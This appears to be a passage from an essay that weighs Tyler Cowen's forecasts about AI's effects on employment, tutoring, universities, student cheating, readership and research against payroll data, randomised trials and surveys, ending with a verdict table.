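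The manager could instead replace experienced agents with novices, who are now nearly as productive and probably cheaper. Judging by the payroll data, this apparently isn't what usually happened. One possible reason is that AI reproduces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, better than tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. New graduates have mostly codified knowledge. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. The result for young workers is not statistically significant after adjusting for education, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

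A firm that hires a novice is also paying to train a future expert, who may later leave for a competitor. If AI does the routine work that used to cover the cost of training, the firm has less reason to pay it. Every firm can then reasonably wait for others to train people, and the industry ends up with too few experienced staff.

### Lawyers, translators, writers and programmers

**Lawyers** show little sign of the decline Cowen imagined. The median American lawyer earned about $151,000 in May 2024 and the median carpenter about $59,000. Carpenters' pay would have to grow nearly 5% a year faster than lawyers' pay to catch up by January 2044. About 93% of 2024 law graduates found work within ten months, a record. Law-school applications were surging in April 2025, although The Atlantic suggested that young people might be trying to avoid a weak job market, as they did after the financial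 crisis.

According to a reader's comment on the economist Kling's blog, Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk in early 2026 that "AI will lead to more lawyers". In May he named lawyers among the likely losers. Both predictions could be right if there are more lawyers but each has less status or income.

**Translators** have done worse. In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI, though those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond. Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes found that translator employment and employers' demand for foreign-language skills both grew more slowly in American regions where people used Google Translate more. They estimated that without this effect the country would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023. This supports Cowen's claim about languages, but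 most of the period they studied came before ChatGPT, so he was extending an existing trend.

**Freelance writers** were among the first to lose work. On one large platform, postings for writing and coding fell by 21% relative to manual jobs within months of ChatGPT's release, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Xiang Hui and colleagues found that freelancers in exposed occupations on Upwork, another platform, lost about 5% of their monthly earnings. Cowen was right about this group, but his column appeared months after Hui and colleagues released their result in the summer of 2023.

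Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied the value of writing well more directly, using applications on Freelancer.com. Employers there used to favour people who sent carefully tailored proposals, but after AI made such proposals easy to produce, employers could infer much less from them about an applicant's ability. Good writing had lost some of its value as a way to stand out, as Cowen expected, though job applications are a narrow test of his prediction.

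**Programmers** have fared differently depending on their age. In the first version of the Stanford study, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Karma reported in 2026 that total employment of developers was at a record high. Job postings on Indeed were far below their 2022 peak by 2025, but most of that fall had come by the end of 2023, which fits over-hiring and interest rates better than AI. After ChatGPT's release, average pay grew somewhat faster for the youngest developers than for older ones. This may be because firms stopped hiring the lowest-paid juniors, which would raise the average even if nobody's pay rose.

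Cowen's forecast about routine office work looks less likely to prove right than his forecast about freelancers. For it to be right, most such jobs would have to disappear by September 2028, yet total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations in ADP's data grew by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026. Overseas call centres, which he had named among the first to disappear, haven't shrunk either. The Philippine outsourcing industry grew from about 1.6 million workers in 2022 to about 1.8 million in 2024.

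### Verdicts

| Claim | Falls due | Verdict at the end of 2025 | With evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will displace many jobs that deal with words, or make them less lucrative | No deadline | Partly held up | Unchanged |
| Writing well will be a less valuable skill | January 2029 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Knowing several languages will be less useful | January 2029, if the same five years apply | Not yet due | Not yet due |
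| A carpenter may have better prospects than a lawyer | January 2044 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Routine office workers will probably lose their jobs | September 2026 to September 2028 | Not yet due | Not yet due, but the trend is against it |
| Programming consultancies that fall behind on AI will be gone | End of 2026 at the latest | Too vague to score | Unchanged |

The grade for the displacement claim is based on losses among freelance writers, translators and young people trying to enter occupations exposed to AI. Lawyers and experienced developers had not suffered in the same way. The forecast about consultancies is too vague to test because Cowen did not say how to identify the firms that had fallen behind, and anyone could claim that a surviving firm had kept up.

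### Did Cowen change his mind in 2026?

In his May 2026 column, Cowen advised readers to look for "messy" jobs, whose tasks keep changing and are hard to describe. He also told them to be wary of working from home, to learn to use AI well, and to consider medicine, running experiments, gathering data or hands-on energy work. Much of this advice follows from his 2023 prediction that people who used AI well and people with practical skills would gain.

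The advice about messy jobs fits the ADP results on tacit knowledge. It is less useful to a new graduate, who has to get a job before learning from it. Cowen also quoted the investor Auren Hoffman, who expected productivity gains to go to "a 23-year-old with AI" rather than to a senior director who refused to learn the tools. In the payroll data so far, the workers who have lost ground are mostly about that age.

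Cowen based his warning about home working on research that found it explained more of young workers' trouble than AI exposure did. He didn't name the study, but his description matches one by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed its method as closely as they could with ADP data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Their data and definition of a junior worker differed from the original study's, so the dispute is still open, but Cowen presented only one side of it.

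Cowen sounds more anxious in the column than in his earlier writing. He called the fear of losing a job to AI "not crazy" and warned that using AI to write a memo in ten minutes instead of four hours would not be enough to keep a job in the long run, at least on the same pay. In March, as paraphrased in TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen says lock in now* (2026), he had urged people to earn as much as they could now because AI would reduce the future value of their skills.

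Cowen's emphasis has changed more than his view. In January 2024 he had already told people who work with words to expect lower earnings, and in May 2026 he still ruled out mass unemployment. But in 2023 he had promised an enduring advantage to people who could use AI, and by 2026 he was telling them that using it to do their old tasks faster would not protect them.

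## Did universities, teaching and writing change as he expected?

Cowen teaches and writes for a living and knows both trades well, so his forecasts about universities and the press were partly about himself. Some of them are weak evidence of his foresight because he could make them come true, such as his prediction that he would give more talks.

### Did AI become a better tutor?

In the January 2023 column where he ruled out mass unemployment, Cowen wrote that language-model tutors "already exist" and "are going to get much better soon". He conceded that they were not always reliable, but expected companies to connect them to search and fact-checking services before long.

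Chatbots improved within weeks. ChatGPT had just earned a D on an economics exam set by Cowen's colleague Bryan Caplan, and in March 2023 GPT-4 earned an A on it. By then Microsoft had built a chatbot into its search engine.

By 2026 a chatbot could tutor for an hour about as well as a professional. In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) tested 2,383 students on questions modelled on the GRE, the American graduate admissions exam, before and after an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos. Students with an AI tutor gained about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. AI and human tutors were equivalent overall and in maths, but not in the verbal section alone. The cheapest AI tutor cost seven cents a session.

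Northcutt and colleagues excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching browser tabs. That is reasonable in a test of the tutor, but many ordinary students do both.

Students adopted AI quickly. *Post-apocalyptic education* (Mollick, 2024) cited a survey in which 82% of American undergraduates had used AI for school. Britain's Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI) found that the share of undergraduates using AI rose from 66% in 2024 to 92% in 2025. OpenAI researchers and outside economists classified ChatGPT conversations in 2025 and found that about a tenth of the messages were requests for tutoring or teaching.

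The claim about better tutors had held up by the end of 2025, and the 2026 evidence strengthens it. It did slightly better than the baseline, the safe prediction that software would improve, because it was less obvious that tutors would be much better soon when the leading chatbot was getting Ds.

### Did students learn more?

In the same column, Cowen predicted a "learning advantage" for people and institutions able to use AI. This needs a separate test, because students can ignore an excellent tutor or use it to avoid thinking. In an experiment at a Turkish high school, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but then did worse on an exam without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) notes in its review of earlier trials that a version guiding students like a tutor avoided this harm.

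Three randomised trials reported in 2026 gave three different answers.

The good result comes from Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks in late 2025, pupils in half of the 48 maths classes worked in pairs with Gemini, Google's chatbot, for two of their four weekly lessons. Teachers set the aims, prepared opening questions and led a discussion afterwards. Pupils in these classes finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, roughly the distance from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The plausible range is from almost nothing (0.03) to about half a standard deviation (0.49). Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote the exams.

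Stronger pupils gained most in the trial, whereas Cowen had expected AI to help weaker performers most in the short term. By the trial's estimates, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average would gain about 0.45, while one who started one standard deviation below would gain only about 0.06.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools for two years. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning site, where they could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what one would expect from Khan Academy without AI, based on earlier research. The typical pupil sent Khanmigo a message on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions where they made a mistake. Most messages were just answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the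 technology is ready "if a keen, engaged student wants to use the technology", but that most students don't use it that way.

The bad result comes from a University of Maryland trial, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026). In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their courses. Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower than in other sections of the same course, and recorded participation in online activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations.

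It is hard to believe that tutoring caused the fall in grades. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, notes that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those had a single session. Liu and colleagues estimate, with less certainty, that grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations across all courses. If the assistant harmed only its users, their grades would have fallen by about 1.9 standard deviations on average (0.29 / 0.15), enough to move an average student into the bottom 3%. Chance or differences in how instructors grade could explain part of the gap. Students may also have taken an official chatbot as permission to use other AI. And only two instructors had the assistant set to guide students, rather than simply answer them, at the end of the term.

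By contrast, a larger university trial in November 2026 found gains in learning. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI aids that instructors built themselves, such as exam practice, coaches that ask questions, and role-play with simulated clients. Classes with the aids scored 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams without AI than classes that had to wait a term for them. The trial had about 7,200 students, but the main estimates rest on a few dozen classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics, and the confidence interval for the lower estimate only just excludes zero.

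Whether students use AI seems to depend on whether a teacher builds it into work they have to do anyway. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that in an Arizona district where teachers assigned the problems, half of 6,000 pupils used an AI maths tutor for at least two problems a week. But *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes trials in which nearly half of the young pupils left to use an AI reading tutor independently never opened it, even though their schools had set time aside.

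Cowen's prediction of a learning advantage therefore partly held up, on both the evidence available by 2025 and later evidence. His qualification, "able to make use of it", accounts for most of the failures, but it also makes the prediction easier to meet.

### Are universities the slowest to adapt?

Cowen made his remark about slow universities in a lecture that Iowa State University's *Tyler Cowen (George Mason University)* dates to 7 September 2023. The Iowa State Daily quoted him as saying that the sector in last place was "actually higher education so far". He was describing the first nine months of ChatGPT, not making a forecast. His forecasts came later. In the homework column that month, he expected big changes to arrive slowly, and in the 2024 column he said professors might not fully adopt AI until a generation had retired.

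"Last" looks wrong as a description of the people who work in universities. Gallup found that roughly six in ten college and university staff used AI in late 2025, about the same share as in finance and nearly twice the share in retail. These figures include occasional users, so they don't show whether teaching changed.

It looks better as a description of institutions. California State University bought ChatGPT access for its 460,000 students in February 2025, and in June Ohio State announced that all its new undergraduates would learn to use AI. But in the 2026 essay *Universities would prefer not to*, Robbins, a literary scholar and former administrator, reported finding no university that had redesigned itself around the technology. The essay cites a Digital Education Council survey of more than 45,000 students and staff. Only 29% of the students thought their instructors were well equipped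 to guide them in using AI, and 17% did in the United States and Canada. In those two countries, 48% said that few or none of their assessments reflected the work they expected to do.

Universities are slow to change how they work, but companies are not clearly faster. In a McKinsey survey published in March 2025, only 21% of organisations using generative AI had fundamentally redesigned any of their workflows. The evidence here does not prove that universities are the slowest to change. It is too early to judge Cowen's forecast about a generation of professors, but classrooms did change slowly through 2025, as he expected.

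In the homework column, Cowen also predicted that teachers who wanted to test knowledge would have to do it in person, which he thought more likely in engineering than in the humanities. This prediction partly held up. Handwritten exams came back, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2025 that sales at the University of California, Berkeley, of blue books, the booklets American students write exams in, had risen by 80% over two academic years. But essay exams are a staple of the humanities, so he was probably wrong about where the change would come.

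His prediction that teaching would shift toward "inspiration, charisma, mentoring" is too vague to score, because he gave neither a date nor a measure. Some evidence suggests that students value these qualities. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, described a randomised trial in which students found AI-assisted classes less interesting and felt less motivated to learn. But even if students prefer a human teacher, universities may not hire or promote professors for being inspiring.

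### What did he expect from cheating?

On 18 May 2025, Cowen (2025) argued in *Everyone's Using AI to Cheat at School. That's a Good Thing* that AI models are good at cheating because they are good at teaching. He reasoned that if AI can do an assignment, the assignment teaches a skill that is easy to copy, and that stricter exams only protect wasteful instruction. He expected AI use for homework to spread "to virtually everyone", employers to disregard grades, and enrolments to shrink.

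The first prediction partly held up. AI use was already close to universal in HEPI's survey, which came out three months before the column, so he was mostly describing what was already known. Only 18% of the students surveyed admitted to putting AI-written text directly into their work, though others surely did so without admitting it. Cheating was also common long before chatbots. *The end of academic honesty, sponsored by ChatGPT* (Scanlon, 2026) cites a survey of 70,000 high-school students in which 95% admitted to some form of dishonesty.

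American enrolment rose by about 1% in autumn 2025. A single autumn can't refute an undated forecast, and the number of American school-leavers is starting to fall for demographic reasons, so a later decline in enrolment wouldn't be strong evidence of AI's effect either. The National Association of Colleges and Employers found that the share of employers screening graduates by grades fell from 73% in 2019 to 37% in late 2022, and most of that shift came before ChatGPT. Neither forecast is due yet, and he won't deserve much credit for either if it comes true.

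The case against the column is that students may need a skill even when AI has it. *Is AI Enhancing Education or Replacing It?* (Shirky, 2025) compared handing an assignment to ChatGPT with lifting a barbell by forklift, since the work is meant to train the person doing it. Shirky wrote that students understood this but still found the shortcut hard to resist. Cowen was less worried. In *Does AI Make Us Stupid?* (Cowen, 2025), a column that June about an MIT study of people writing with ChatGPT, he advised readers, "Do not panic". He had good reason to doubt the study, which had only 54 participants, but the Turkish experiment is harder to dismiss.

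He later moved some way toward his critics. In May 2025 he called AI's damage to grading an "out-of-control" problem and said that supervised exams missed the point. In a February 2026 interview for EconTalk (2026), he called the cheating problem "much overrated" and proposed solving it with supervised exams. Colleges would lock students in a room for 2 or 3% of their written work and question anyone whose performance dropped sharply. The proposal is clever because a single supervised essay provides a check on every essay the student has handed in before. He acknowledged that it would also catch some students who were merely nervous.

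### Should a third of college go to AI?

Cowen's best-known idea about universities is that a third of college time should go to teaching students how to use AI. The University of Austin's *Tyler Cowen is bullish on AI education* reports that he set it out in a lecture on 8 January 2026, a week after the window for his forecasts closed. He had floated it earlier, and in the May 2025 column he called it a "nonstarter" because universities lacked people to teach it. It gets no verdict because it is a proposal rather than a forecast.

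In *Tyler Cowen's AI campus*, a post that excerpts an essay by the economist Arnold Kling, Cowen explained that this third of the time would not come out of other subjects. For example, students might learn to use AI by reading Homer's *Odyssey* with it. He also wanted them to spend many hours writing without AI, because writing is a way of thinking. He suggested that a small college that can't offer a course on Tudor England let a student take it with a human coach and an AI that sets the readings and quizzes.

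One good objection is that the skill may date quickly. Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, thought people would work out prompting within a year or two, and Cowen agreed that prompting would matter less over time. Kling's answer is that the tools are changing so fast that students need a lot of practice now, which is a better argument for a temporary programme than for rebuilding a degree. Staffing remains the most practical difficulty. Cowen suggested, half-seriously, that students who had learned by cheating could teach the professors. Econlib's *AI and the Art of Judgment* raises a deeper worry, close to Shirky's, that people who hand in mostly AI-generated work never build the abilities that AI should free them to use.

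Li and colleagues' trial somewhat supports his idea of teaching AI through ordinary subjects, but its instructors knew their subjects and chose particular uses of AI. The trial provides no evidence on whether a third is the right amount.

### Are fewer people reading?

In his January 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen suspected that fewer people would read any given piece of his work, because they would spend the time playing with GPT. He expected to invest more in talks, meetings and "charisma". In February 2026 he told Roberts that he was writing somewhat less and podcasting much more, and that he had changed how he spent at least half of his time. To his credit, he took his forecast seriously, but that isn't evidence that it was right. He controls how many talks he gives, and without readership figures nobody else can check whether fewer people read each piece.

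Cowen's general prediction, that AI would draw readers away from writers, has held up for publishers in general, though he imagined people chatting with GPT for fun, not reading a summary above the search results. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked through to a website in 8% of Google searches that showed an AI summary and in 15% of those that did not. The two kinds of search differ, so the summary may not explain the whole gap. The Reuters Institute also reported in January 2026 that Google had sent a third fewer visitors to more than 2,500 news sites over the previous year.

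His forecast that well-known writers could "ride it out" can't yet be judged. It looks plausible so far, since Substack, where readers mostly pay for individual writers, passed five million paid subscriptions in March 2025.

Cowen has also recommended writing for AI readers. In the interview released in January 2025, he told Patel that he was writing his next book even more for the AIs than his last one, and he later described them to Roberts as "my best readers". He wants future models to know how he thinks. AI companies do collect a lot of text. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, reported in 2025 that Anthropic's crawlers fetched tens of thousands of pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back to websites. But nobody has shown that a writer gains anything by following Cowen's advice.

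### Did AI change research?

In the January 2023 post, Cowen made two claims that go beyond his own career. He predicted that people who learned to use GPT would be "significantly more productive", and that in the short run they would use it more for ideas than for copy.

Researchers soon used AI to write text. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues looked for words that suddenly became common after ChatGPT, such as "delves", in 15 million biomedical abstracts. They estimated that at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024 were written with help from a language model. Weixin Liang and colleagues put the share at up to 22% in computer science by September 2024. Word counts can't identify scientists who asked a model for an idea and wrote it up themselves, so these figures can't show whether AI mattered more for ideas or for writing. In OpenAI's data, about two-thirds of writing requests asked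 ChatGPT to improve or translate the user's own text, rather than to supply ideas or write something new. Cowen's second claim is too vague to score.

The productivity claim has better support. Keigo Kusumegi and colleagues studied about two million research preprints and found that scientists who began using language models then posted roughly 25% to nearly 90% more papers, depending on the field and the group. Polished prose also stopped being a sign of a good paper. More papers don't necessarily mean more knowledge, and scientists who adopt AI early may be unusually ambitious, which could explain some of the increase.

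In 2026 researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 American and British scientists. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al.) reports that the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and that almost half used it every day. People can misjudge such savings badly, as METR's programmers did. The survey also found that 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, by their own account, while 25% said theirs had shrunk, as Cowen's bottleneck argument predicts. His productivity claim had partly held up by 2025, because output had risen, but the value of that output was unproven and the survey doesn't settle it.

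Few of Cowen's predictions about economics itself can be checked. According to an audience member's notes on his 2023 Hayek lecture in London, he said that charisma and personal networks would be worth more. A bolder forecast appears only in a summary that the note-taker had GPT-4 write, which says that language models trained on financial data could transform central banking within two years. That had not happened by mid-2025, but the forecast can't count against him because the wording is GPT-4's.
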